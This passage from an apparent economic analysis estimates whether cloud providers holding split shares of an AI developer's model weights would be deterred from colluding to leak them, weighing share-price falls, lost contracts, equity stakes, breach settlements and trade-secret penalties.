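Mutallimov and colleagues regard accounts as better evidence than share prices, which shift with investors' mood. Both are useful for estimating L. Accounts can correct for an overreaction by investors, but four quarters of accounts are too few to capture all the losses from a lawsuit that takes three years or a customer who leaves when a long contract ends. Investors try to price in these later losses. A host's managers also answer to its shareholders, so the prospect of a sharp fall in the share price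 could deter them even if the fall later proved excessive.

### Falls at cloud and software providers

Most companies in these samples lost their own customers' data. A hosting provider instead holds data for another business, which could move to a competitor. Two studies cover providers directly.

Parameswaran, Venkatesan and Gupta (2013), in *Cloud Computing Security Announcements*, found that news of a cloud security breach significantly lowered the share prices of both the affected company and its competitors. Even announcements of new security measures had the same effect, perhaps because they reminded investors of the risk. The cloud business was young in 2013, and investors may since have stopped treating a breach at one provider as bad news for the others.

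If competitors still lose value, that weakens the deterrent that Deng and colleagues proposed, in which a cloud company exposes its partner and takes over the partner's customers. Investors who mark down the competitors evidently don't expect them to gain enough customers to offset the damage to the whole industry. A cloud company's own shares could then fall if it reports a colluding partner.

If a breach also lowers competitors' shares, using them as a benchmark understates the provider's loss. For example, if the provider's shares fall by 2% and its competitors' by 1%, a researcher would record a loss of 1%, half the true figure. Tosun's comparison companies had negative abnormal returns of around 0.6% on the days near the disclosure, against almost 1% for the hacked companies. Over the whole window, however, the comparison group's returns were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

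*Third-party induced cyber incidents* (Benaroch, 2021) comes closest to the case of a cloud provider hosting model weights. It covers 1,397 incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, 246 of them caused through a third party such as a cloud provider. In those 246, the client companies' shares fell about as much as companies' shares did after incidents they caused themselves. Small providers' shares fell significantly more, but large providers' shares showed no discernible drop.

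Taken at face value, Benaroch's result is bad news for a developer that splits its weights between the largest cloud companies. Those companies have the most to lose in principle, but the result suggests that investors barely react when one of them fails a client.

Other studies only partly support Benaroch's finding that larger companies' shares fall less. Block also found this, but the result has the weaknesses described above. Maréchal and colleagues found that larger companies' shares fell slightly less, but the difference appeared with only one estimation method and was significant only at the 10% level. Tosun concludes that larger companies' shares fall more.

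The way Tosun set up his regression may explain the disagreement. To test for size, he marked the hacked companies that were larger than the median and compared them with all the others, both smaller hacked companies and companies that had not been hacked. A significant result therefore shows that the larger hacked companies' share prices fell, but not that they fell further than those of the smaller ones. Even his smaller companies were mostly substantial corporations, so his sample is weak evidence about a host worth $1 billion.

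Okta runs the login systems through which other companies' employees reach their software, so a breach at Okta can expose its clients. In October 2023 it disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen credential to enter its customer-support system. Its shares fell by about 11% that day, cutting about $1.5 billion from a market value of about $14 billion. They had also fallen by more than 10% over two days in March 2022, after hackers published screenshots from the computer of a contractor's support engineer. Okta later reported that the 2022 intruder had reached the accounts of only two customers.

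Investors evidently reacted to doubts about Okta's reliability as much as to the known damage. This matters for collusion because a leak of one developer's weights would directly harm one customer but give all the others a reason to worry. However, Okta is unusually sensitive to breaches because it sells security and has no other large business. The fall in its share price may also have been partly temporary. By March 2024 the shares were above their level before the October disclosure, although technology shares in general had risen strongly over the same period.

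### Why a large provider's loss is hard to see

Benaroch found no discernible drop in large providers' share prices after breaches, but this doesn't establish how much they lost. A very large company's market value moves by tens of billions of dollars in an ordinary week, so a loss of several billion would not be discernible.

Residual volatility is the standard deviation of the part of a share's return that the market doesn't explain. For a cloud company worth $3 trillion with a daily residual volatility of 1.2%, the standard deviation over three days is 1.2% × √3 = 2.1%, or $62 billion. A single fall has to exceed about $122 billion to be statistically significant. The table repeats the calculation for two smaller hosts, with higher assumed volatilities because smaller companies' shares usually fluctuate more.

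| Value of the host | Daily residual volatility | Standard deviation of a 3-day CAR | In dollars | Smallest significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 1.2% | 2.1% | $62 billion | $122 billion |
| $100 billion | 2% | 3.5% | $3.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| $10 billion | 3% | 5.2% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |

A 1.3% fall, which Maréchal and colleagues estimate for data breaches, would take $39 billion off the value of the $3 trillion company, more than most hosts are worth. But that is only about 0.6 standard deviations, so nobody could tell it from the movement of an ordinary week. Okta's 11% fall in one day stood out because it was almost four standard deviations, given the stock's daily volatility of 3%.

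Averaging over several incidents helps, but only for large losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 1.3% at companies like this one, a researcher would need about 20 incidents. Detecting an average loss of 0.1%, or $3 billion, would take about 3,400 incidents, more than twice as many as in Benaroch's whole sample.

So his result sets only a loose upper limit on how much large providers lose. If 50 of his incidents involved large providers and their shares had a daily residual volatility of 1.5% (both assumed figures), an average fall of more than about 0.7% would have been statistically significant. It is therefore unlikely that large providers typically lose several percent of their value after a client's data leaks. But for a provider worth $3 trillion, any loss from zero to $21 billion (0.7%) would fit his finding.

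That range is too wide to be useful to a developer. Suppose that two such companies hold weight shares of the $6 billion model from the earlier example and can rebuild it together. If each would lose $21 billion, the break-even detection probability, p*, is 6/42, or about 14%, so even a modest chance of discovery makes collusion unprofitable. If each would lose $3 billion, p* is 100%. If each would lose $1 billion, p* is 300%, and they would profit from collusion even if they were certain to be caught. Share prices can't show which case applies, so for the largest hosts a developer has to estimate L by adding up the separate costs, chiefly lost profit from departing customers and legal bills.

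## Whether customers leave, and what the AI developer's own contract is worth

When customers leave a host, the lost revenue may show in its accounts even if it is too small to see in its share price. SolarWinds, Rackspace and Microsoft each kept most of its business after a widely reported breach.

### What customers did after three breaches

SolarWinds sells software that companies use to monitor their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its updates and used that code to enter customers' systems. The hackers worked for Russian intelligence. Customers had an unusually good reason to leave, because the intruders had got in through the product itself.

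Before the attack, more than 90% of SolarWinds customers renewed their maintenance contracts, which cover updates and support. In February 2021 the company expected that rate to fall to the low or mid 80s for the year. According to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*, the first-quarter rate was 87%. Government customers renewed slightly less often than commercial ones, but the largest customer, a federal one, renewed and expanded its licence. Only the email security company Mimecast had publicly announced that it was leaving.

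SolarWinds' 12-month renewal rate fell from 92% to 88% over the year after the disclosure, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The company was earning about $490 million a year from maintenance in early 2021, so the four-point fall cost it roughly $20 million a year, or 2% of its revenue. The rate rose to 96% by the end of 2023, according to Statementdog's *SolarWinds Corp (SWI) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of an earnings call.

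The renewal rate doesn't count any potential customers the breach put off. According to CRN, revenue from new licences fell by a third in the first quarter of 2021, from $37 million to $24.9 million, while subscription revenue rose by 16%. Some customers were probably switching from licences to subscriptions, so the breach may explain only part of the fall. The company's total revenue grew by 4% that quarter. By the third quarter it was 1.9% lower than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2021).

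Rackspace runs cloud systems for other businesses, which makes it more like a host. In December 2022, criminals attacked its hosted email service with ransomware, and Rackspace shut the service down for good. It moved the customers to Microsoft 365, as it had already planned to do, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace confirms customer data was hit in ransomware attack*. Management said in AllMind's *RXT Q4 2022 Earnings Call* that the service brought in less than 1% of revenue. SiliconANGLE (2023) put 2022 revenue at $3.1 billion, so the service brought in at most about $31 million a year.

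Rackspace (2023) reported that total revenue in the first full quarter after the attack was 2% lower than a year earlier. Revenue from public cloud, where customers use shared machines, grew by 7%. That implies a fall of about 12% in private cloud, where each customer has its own machines. By the last quarter of 2023, Rackspace reported a 14% fall in private cloud revenue over the year and a 5% fall in public cloud revenue.

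It is hard to tell how much the attack contributed. On the earnings call transcribed in Statementdog's *Rackspace Technology Inc (RXT) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, management blamed the private-cloud decline on decisions customers had made 12 to 18 months earlier, when Rackspace was neglecting that business. The attack happened in the middle of that period. But Rackspace was already struggling before the attack. In the third quarter of 2022, it wrote $405 million off the value of businesses it had bought.

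Rackspace wrote off another $129 million after the ransomware attack and attributed this mainly to the attack and "other macroeconomic factors", according to Proteus Cyber's *Rackspace's costs to deal with ransomware attack top $10 million*. That is over four times the email service's annual revenue, so Rackspace must also have lowered its forecasts for other products. Much of the write-off overlaps with the earlier fall in Rackspace's share price.

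In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to China had obtained one of its signing keys and used it to read the email of more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate.

Customers nevertheless kept signing contracts. A cloud company's backlog is revenue that customers have committed to but the company has not yet earned. S&P Global (2025) reported that Microsoft's backlog was $392 billion in late 2025, almost twice the figure two years earlier. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that it was $625 billion a few months later, up $327 billion in a year.

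OpenAI accounted for 45% of the $625 billion backlog. The other customers' commitments, about $344 billion, were at least 15% above the whole backlog of a year earlier, which rules out a mass departure. Some government agencies could have left without the total showing it, because the backlog combines all commercial customers.

### Why customers stay

In October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lasted about 15 hours and disrupted hundreds of companies. Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said in a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal that AWS was unlikely to lose a meaningful amount of business, because moving work between clouds is difficult and the whole industry was short of capacity. He did expect more customers to spread their systems over several providers.

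Rackspace says in its *Form 10-K* for 2022 that companies often have to rewrite their software when they move, that simply copying it across can lead to large cost overruns, and that the biggest cloud companies charge fees for taking data out. Rackspace sells help with such moves, so it has an interest in making them sound difficult, but Rana's view is similar.

AWS lost money and goodwill from the outage and had good reason to prevent another, so customers could trust its motives even if they doubted its engineering. But a host caught colluding to leak model weights would have shown that it would harm a customer for profit. Switching costs and scarce capacity would still slow customers down, but more of them would want to leave than after an outage.

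A provider can also lose standing without losing much revenue. After studying incidents caused through third parties, Benaroch looked at *InformationWeek*'s annual ranking of companies that lead in information technology. According to *Cyber Failures and IT Capability Reputation*, from Syracuse University's Whitman School, companies whose incidents exposed serious weaknesses fell in the ranking in proportion to how serious those weaknesses were. It's unclear how much business companies lose as a result.

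Many of a host's customers, such as a retailer running its website, have no model weights to lose. They might stay even if they disapprove of the collusion. AI developers have the most reason to leave, and their contracts are now among hosts' largest.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised their hosts

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, summarises the minimum payments that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026, before its stock-market listing. Anthropic must make these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI's commitments are known less precisely. TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion* covers the Oracle contract, The Information reports the Microsoft contract, and The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* mentions an extra $100 billion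 for Amazon.

| Developer | Host | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion | Five years from 2027 | $60 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | – | – |
| OpenAI | Amazon | At least $100 billion | – | – |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
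| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, partly through other providers. Its obligations to all suppliers total $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

The two developers account for about half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a report in The Information that The Decoder cited in May 2026. Reuters could not verify the report (CNA, *Anthropic commits to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips*), but it is consistent with the individual contracts.

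Of the cloud providers, Oracle depends most on a single developer. IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), a consultancy page updated since, puts Oracle's backlog at $664 billion in August 2026, so OpenAI's $300 billion contract alone would be about 45% of it. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business was earning $7.4 billion a quarter at the time, or about $30 billion a year, and the contract should eventually bring in twice that.

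### From contract value to loss

A host that loses a contract also avoids some costs and can rent the capacity to somebody else. Its expected loss is therefore

contract value × chance of leaving × profit margin − profit from replacement customers.

Amazon's contract with Anthropic is a useful example because its terms are public. Suppose that, with nine years of the contract left, Anthropic discovered collusion by Amazon. At $11 billion a year, the remaining payments would total $99 billion. Discounting them at 10% a year reduces this to about $66 billion in today's money. Assuming a 90% chance that Anthropic leaves and a 25% profit margin for Amazon, Amazon's expected loss is about $15 billion before counting any profit from replacement customers, or about 0.5% of its market value.

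The 25% margin assumes that Amazon also stops paying for the capacity. That is reasonable for data centres it hasn't built yet. Once the chips are installed, leaving a data centre idle saves little apart from electricity, so Amazon might lose 80% of the revenue until it found another customer. The table shows how the loss depends on how long that takes, assuming that new customers pay the same price.

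| Time until other customers fill the capacity | Loss if Amazon avoids the costs (25% margin) | Loss if it has already paid for chips and buildings (80% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $15 billion | $48 billion |
| One year | $2.4 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Three months | $0.6 billion | $2 billion |
| No gap | Nothing | Nothing |

The $48 billion is an extreme case, because Amazon would not keep replacing chips in an empty data centre for nine years.

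The length of the gap matters more than any other assumption. Suppose two hosts with contracts like this one can rebuild the $6 billion model from the earlier examples, and the contracts are all they stand to lose. At the 25% margin, the break-even detection probability, p*, is 20% if nobody fills the capacity. With a one-year gap, p* rises to 125%, so even certain detection would not deter them. At the 80% margin, p* with a one-year gap is about 39%.

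In late 2026, a short gap looked more likely than a long one. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter alone, and this turned the previous quarter's operating profit into a loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A developer that needs capacity this urgently would probably take whatever another developer gave up. If short-term prices exceeded those in the old contract, a host could earn more after its customer left.

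A developer's departure also helps its old host find new customers. If every data centre is full, the developer can find space elsewhere only by outbidding other customers. Those customers then need capacity, and the old host has some available.

The gap may be longer in some cases. Part of Amazon's capacity for Anthropic runs on Amazon's own chips, and a new customer might have to adapt its software to them. A very large contract is also harder to replace. A one-year gap at $60 billion a year, the size of OpenAI's contract with Oracle, would cost $13 billion at the 25% margin and $41 billion at the 80% margin. The shortage also may not last nine years, especially since much of the demand comes from two developers whose growth is uncertain.

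A provider that leaked weights could also lose more than one contract. Amazon hosts both OpenAI and Anthropic, and if it leaked one developer's weights, the other would have good reason to leave too. Replacing both customers at once would take longer than replacing one.

Hosts also earn fees from selling the developers' models. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to such partners rose $2.7 billion from a year earlier, which implies an annual rate of at least $5.4 billion in fees.

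If the three hosts split all of that equally, each would earn $1.8 billion a year, almost two-thirds of the $2.75 billion annual profit assumed for Amazon's hosting contract. Renting the servers to someone else would not replace these fees, although some customers would presumably switch to another model the same host sells.

### How quickly a developer could leave

The contracts make it hard for Anthropic to leave a cloud provider on suspicion alone. According to Sean, Anthropic can't cancel its agreement with Amazon unless Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. The agreement with Microsoft has a similar exception for breach, and Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

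If a developer moved its work without proof of collusion, it could pay two hosts for the same capacity while the first host lost nothing. Lost hosting revenue deters collusion only if the developer can prove the collusion, and even then the host might argue that deleting its copy of the model remedies the breach.

Shorter contracts would deter hosts more. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceXAI for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Such a clause lets a developer that only suspects a leak leave without going to court. But the host can leave too, and developers use long contracts to secure capacity in a shortage.

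Finding other capacity also takes time. Anthropic needed most of a year to line up the deals described in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Anthropic warns in its filing, the Hindustan Times reports, that moving its workloads would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make it use computing power less efficiently. It trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to Techzine's *Anthropic said to commit to $200B in AI capacity on Google Cloud*. That experience should make moving easier for Anthropic than for a developer that knows only one kind of chip, if another host has the right chips available.

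Collusion makes the problem worse because it involves at least two hosts. If Amazon and Google colluded, Anthropic would want to leave both, which would mean replacing about $27.5 billion of capacity a year. Microsoft would have to supply five times as much as it has agreed to in order to replace all of that capacity. Anthropic would also lose two of the three clouds that sell its models. Anthropic might well stay with one of the two hosts for a year or more while it looked for alternatives, and that host would keep earning money from it.

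The 90% chance of leaving in the example is therefore realistic only over several years. A developer that is certain to leave eventually might still be unable to leave in the first few months.

### Hosts that own part of the developer

Some hosts would also lose money as investors. After Anthropic's listing, planned for November 2026, Amazon was to own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake carries voting rights. At the planned price range, Amazon's stake was worth $135 billion to $150 billion and Google's $125 billion to $140 billion. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its loan notes into stock.

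Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, according to The Information. Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026 (Belkhit, 2026, *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension*).

These stakes could deter collusion even when detection is unlikely. If leaked weights let competitors undercut Anthropic, the company and the stakes lose value whether or not anyone finds out who leaked the weights. This loss therefore counts as a deduction from the hosts' gain, V, not as part of L. If Amazon and Google together gained $6 billion from the weights, a fall of just over 2% in Anthropic's value would cancel that gain.

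The deterrent disappears if the hosts can use the weights without hurting Anthropic. For example, they might study the model privately to improve their own models, and Anthropic might lose no customers for years. The hosts would then keep their gain, and their stakes in Anthropic would hold their value.

### Hosts that build rival models

Google develops the Gemini models, and according to S&P Global (2026), Amazon and Microsoft are also building their own language models. In its filing, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, and warns that they could favour their own models. A host that competes with the developer might gain from harming it, as well as from whatever it could do with the weights.

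Whether a cloud provider would gain from a leak depends on how much of the developer's lost business it captures. If a leak reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion, Google's stake would lose about $6.9 billion, so Google would come out ahead only if the extra business for Gemini were worth more than that. For a loss of any size, Google would have to capture more than 13.7% of the value Anthropic lost. Microsoft would have to capture more than 27% of the value OpenAI lost.

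Google could plausibly pass 13.7% if customers left Anthropic because they no longer trusted it, since few companies offer comparable models. But a leak of weights is more likely to hurt Anthropic by making a similar model available cheaply. Customers would then get most of the lost value through lower prices, and Google might have to cut its own prices too. A rival host would prefer to keep the weights secret, which would also preserve its stake.

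Hosting income gives a rival less reason to protect the developer than the size of the contracts suggests. Anthropic owes its minimum payments even if it loses customers and needs less computing power, so a host would lose this income only if Anthropic left or could no longer pay. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, so a moderate fall in sales would not have stopped the payments.

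A host that competes with the developer and owns no stake in it has the least to lose. PitchBook calls SpaceX's AI division a direct competitor of Anthropic, and its contract with Anthropic is worth $15 billion a year. If such a host could find another customer within the 90-day notice period, it would lose almost nothing when the developer left, and it would gain from any customers who moved to its own models. A developer would be better off with a host that owns a large stake in it or would struggle to replace the developer's business.

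## Fines, lawsuits and limits on liability

If a host can quickly find another customer for the developer's capacity, most of its losses from a leak would have to come from lawsuits and fines. These costs are small for a large company after ordinary data breaches.

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists the largest class-action settlements of 2026 over cyberattacks. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The cable company Comcast agreed to pay $117 million after intruders accessed the data of up to 35.1 million customers. Conduent, which processes documents and payments for other organisations, agreed to pay $80 million over a breach that affected about 62 million people. The successor of the bankrupt genetic-testing company 23andMe has to pay victims $46.75 million, and 42 state attorneys general settled for another $18 million.

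$117 million is about 0.004% of the value of a $3 trillion cloud company. If two hosts each lost that much for leaking the $6 billion model from the earlier examples, the break-even detection probability, p*, would be about 2,600%, so they would profit even if they were certain to be caught.

The company may not bear the whole cost of a settlement. In a filing that Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes, Conduent says it has cyber insurance and "does not expect this settlement to have a material impact" on its finances.

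Fines for poor security are often smaller still. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's data-protection regulator fined 23andMe £2.3 million and the password manager LastPass £1.2 million, while LastPass's class action cost it up to $24.5 million. In December 2024, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €251 million, one of the largest European fines for a breach but about 0.16% of Meta's revenue for the year. European law allows fines of up to 2% of worldwide revenue for inadequate security and up to 4% for more serious violations, but regulators rarely impose fines near those limits. In 2019 the UK regulator announced plans to fine British Airways £183 million over a breach, but a year later it fined the airline £20 million.

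### Who pays when a provider is involved

Customers have often paid the settlement when data leaked from their cloud provider's systems. In 2019 a hacker who had been an AWS engineer copied the records of about 98 million Americans that the bank Capital One stored on AWS, but Capital One paid the $190 million settlement. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the deal also released AWS from further claims, and Capital One paid its regulators an $80 million penalty. In 2026 the bank agreed to pay another $35 million (presumably Canadian dollars) to victims in Canada, according to Canada NewsWire's *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026).

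In 2024, hackers took data from customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud company that stores and analyses other businesses' data. One of those customers was the phone company AT&T. *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a judge approved AT&T's $177 million settlement on 2 October 2026, with $59 million of it going to the victims' lawyers. Only $28 million of the total concerns the Snowflake breach. The other $149 million settles claims over a separate leak that included Social Security numbers, according to FOX 4's *Millions of AT&T customers to receive payouts* (2026).

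Snowflake may still have contributed privately. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2025) requires AT&T to "pay or cause to be paid" the $28 million, so someone else could supply the money. It also releases Snowflake from these claims. In its March 2026 annual report, Snowflake said that its payments to compensate other companies for claims against them had not been material in the previous three financial years. But most of AT&T's money is due only after final approval, so a contribution might have come too late for that report.

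In 2025 hackers used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to reach data belonging to many of Oracle's customers. Dartmouth College is the latest of those customers to settle. It agreed to pay $750,000, and a judge was due to consider final approval on 5 November 2026 (Levine, 2026, *Dartmouth Oracle Data Breach Settlement*). Berg (2026) puts the number of people affected at nearly 97,000.

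Providers do pay when they handle the data themselves. Conduent is one example. Another is Doxim, which supplies software to credit unions and agreed to pay $5.5 million over a breach of its own network, according to National Law Review's *Doxim Data Breach Settlement Underscores Third-Party Data Security Risk* (2026).

| Breach | Who agreed to pay | People affected | Settlement | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
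| Capital One's data on AWS | Capital One | 98 million | $190 million | $1.94 |
| Comcast | Comcast | 35.1 million | $117 million | $3.33 |
| Conduent | Conduent | 62 million | $80 million | $1.29 |
| Doxim | Doxim | 1.1 million | $5.5 million | $5.00 |
| Dartmouth's data in Oracle's software | Dartmouth | 97,000 | $0.75 million | $7.73 |

### Claims that are still open

Several large providers are still defending claims, so it is too early to conclude that they escape liability. In October 2025 a federal judge in Montana refused to dismiss the main claims against Snowflake. At least 165 organisations had lost data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Snowflake's annual report, says the two sides were exchanging evidence and the company could not estimate its loss.

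The case was still open in August 2026, when the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation transferred another lawsuit into it. According to the panel's *Transfer Order* (2026), the hackers allegedly took the data of more than 500 million people. At the $1.29 to $3.33 per person that Conduent and Comcast agreed to pay, claims from 500 million people would cost $645 million to $1.7 billion.

Snowflake will probably owe less than that, because some of the victims can no longer sue it. AT&T's settlement covers AT&T customers. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) permanently ended the claims of another group, whose data came from the car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts.

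Oracle faces claims too. By January 2026 a court in Texas had combined 34 class actions over the Oracle breach, according to the law firm Cohen & Malad in *Lynn Toops Named to Leadership in Oracle Data Breach Class Action*. Levine notes that Dartmouth's settlement covers only the claims against Dartmouth. In September 2026 a judge in California largely refused to dismiss a class action over weaknesses in Salesforce's cloud platform, Rothauser (2026) reported in *Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach*. These rulings let the cases continue but do not decide whether the provider is liable.

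### Why these amounts are a poor guide to a weight leak

The settlements compensate people whose personal data leaked, and their size depends on how many people were affected and how sensitive the data was. Model weights are not ordinarily personal data, so a host that leaks them would not normally face a class action by millions of people. There may be exceptions, because a model can memorise parts of its training text. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

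If model weights leaked, the developer, not individual consumers, would sue. Someone whose phone records leak may receive $7 and has little reason to hire a lawyer, while a developer could claim billions and afford to litigate for years. Capital One, a cloud customer, settled with the victims of its 2019 breach. A host that leaked weights couldn't count on its customer to do the same, because the customer would be the victim.

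A developer suing over leaked weights would rely on contract and trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished weights should qualify, and splitting them between hosts is good evidence that the developer took such steps. Published weights would not qualify, but providers don't need to collude to obtain them.

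### Penalties for stealing a trade secret

Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a court can fine an organisation that steals a trade secret for commercial gain up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to that organisation, whichever is greater. The $5 million figure rises to $10 million if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. The individuals involved can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government.

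The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue as well. The court can award the owner's actual loss, plus any of the thief's gains not already counted in that loss. If the theft was "willful and malicious", the court can add up to twice that amount in exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. A secret agreement between hosts to rebuild a model would probably meet that standard.

Suppose that a court fines each colluding host three times what the weights were worth to it. The fines then add up to 3V, and

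p* = V / 3V = 1/3.

A fine of 3V therefore deters collusion by itself only if the hosts have more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. For the $6 billion model, the fines would total $18 billion. With a 30% chance of paying, the hosts expect to lose $5.4 billion, so they would still profit from colluding. With a 40% chance, they expect to lose $7.2 billion, which is more than they would gain.

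The result holds for a model of any value because the penalty grows with the gain. In principle, this solves a problem with the fixed settlements above, which are trivial when the secret is worth billions. The table shows p* for other combinations of penalties.

| What the hosts pay in total | Amount for the $6 billion model | p* |
|---|---|---|
| Damages equal to their gain | $6 billion | 100% |
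| Half the maximum fine | $9 billion | 67% |
| The maximum fine | $18 billion | 33% |
| Damages equal to their gain, plus maximum exemplary damages | $18 billion | 33% |
| The maximum fine and the tripled damages | $36 billion | 17% |

Having to hand over only their gain would not deter the hosts unless they were certain to be caught. A fine and damages together could deter them even if the chance of being caught were much lower, because they would pay both the fine to the government and the damages to the developer.

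Damages could also exceed three times the hosts' gain if the developer lost more than the hosts gained. If a leak cost the developer $20 billion and earned the hosts $6 billion, tripled damages would be $60 billion and p* would be 10%. The fine could also be somewhat larger, because the Economic Espionage Act counts the research costs a thief avoided as part of the secret's value. A host that had planned to build its own model would have avoided more of these costs than one that only rents out servers.

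These are maximum penalties, and a small host may not be worth enough to pay them.

The probability in the one-third result is also lower than the chance of being detected. The host pays only if someone discovers the collusion, proves who took part, and wins in court. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while in a civil case the developer only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. If investigators have a 50% chance of identifying the hosts, the developer then has a 60% chance of winning, and the court awards 3V, the expected payment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 3V = 0.9V. The hosts would still make a small profit. (These probabilities are invented.)

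### How much of a large award survives

Courts sometimes award the maximum, as in Motorola's case against Hytera. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had hired engineers who brought thousands of Motorola's confidential files and some of its source code with them. In 2020 a jury in Chicago awarded Motorola $764.6 million for trade-secret theft and copyright infringement. The trial judge later cut this to $543.7 million.

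In 2024 an appeals court ordered a further cut to the copyright damages but upheld all $407.4 million in trade secret damages. That sum was $135.8 million in compensation plus twice as much in exemplary damages, the legal maximum. The court also let Motorola recover profits from sales outside the United States because part of the wrongdoing took place in the country. A developer could use the same reasoning against a host that sold access to the stolen model abroad.

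Appian, a software company, had less success against its competitor Pegasystems, which it accused of paying a contractor to reveal how Appian's product worked. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded Appian just over $2 billion under the state's trade secret law. Two years later the state's Court of Appeals threw out the award and ordered a new trial. Among other errors, the trial judge had required Appian to prove only Pegasystems' total sales, leaving Pegasystems to show which sales were unrelated to the trade secrets.

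A developer could run into the same difficulty if a host privately studied the stolen weights to improve its own model, because the developer would have to show how much of that model's revenue came from the theft. Revenue would be fairly easy to establish if the host openly sold access to the stolen model. The developer could claim its own lost profits instead, but a host that kept the weights private may have caused few.

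These two cases show that a developer should not assume a penalty of 3V just because the law allows it, but they are too few to estimate what fraction of a large award typically survives. If hosts expect a penalty to average half the maximum, their chance of paying it has to exceed two-thirds to deter them.

Delay weakens the threat further. Motorola sued in 2017, and the appeals court ruled more than seven years later. At the 10% discount rate used earlier for Amazon's contract, a payment of 3V in seven years is worth about 1.54V today. If the hosts receive their gain at the start, p* rises from 33% to 65%. Interest on the award would offset some of this rise, and delay would matter less to a host with a lower discount rate.

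Hytera was also hard to collect from, since much of its business was in China and its US subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy soon after the verdict. A large American cloud company couldn't avoid payment so easily, because it has data centres and bank accounts that a US court can reach.

### Export controls and the EU AI Act

Leaking weights abroad could also break export rules. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but that May it said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. In any case, two American hosts that kept the rebuilt weights in the United States and away from foreign nationals would not be exporting them.

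Where US export controls do apply, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the hosts sold the weights abroad for V and paid a penalty of 2V, p* would be 50%. This penalty is a weaker deterrent than the maximum fine for trade-secret theft, but the government could impose both.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattacks and theft. A developer that fails risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This duty falls on the company that offers the model, which normally doesn't include a host that only stores weight shares. The developer could therefore face an investigation over a leak that its hosts caused. A host that rebuilt the model and offered it to EU customers under its own name might also become subject to the Act, but one that used it privately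 or sold it elsewhere probably would not.

### Limits in cloud contracts

The developer can also sue for breach of contract, but cloud contracts usually limit what a provider owes. Recent versions of the standard terms for AWS and Google Cloud limit most claims to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude lost profits, which could be most of the developer's loss after a leak.

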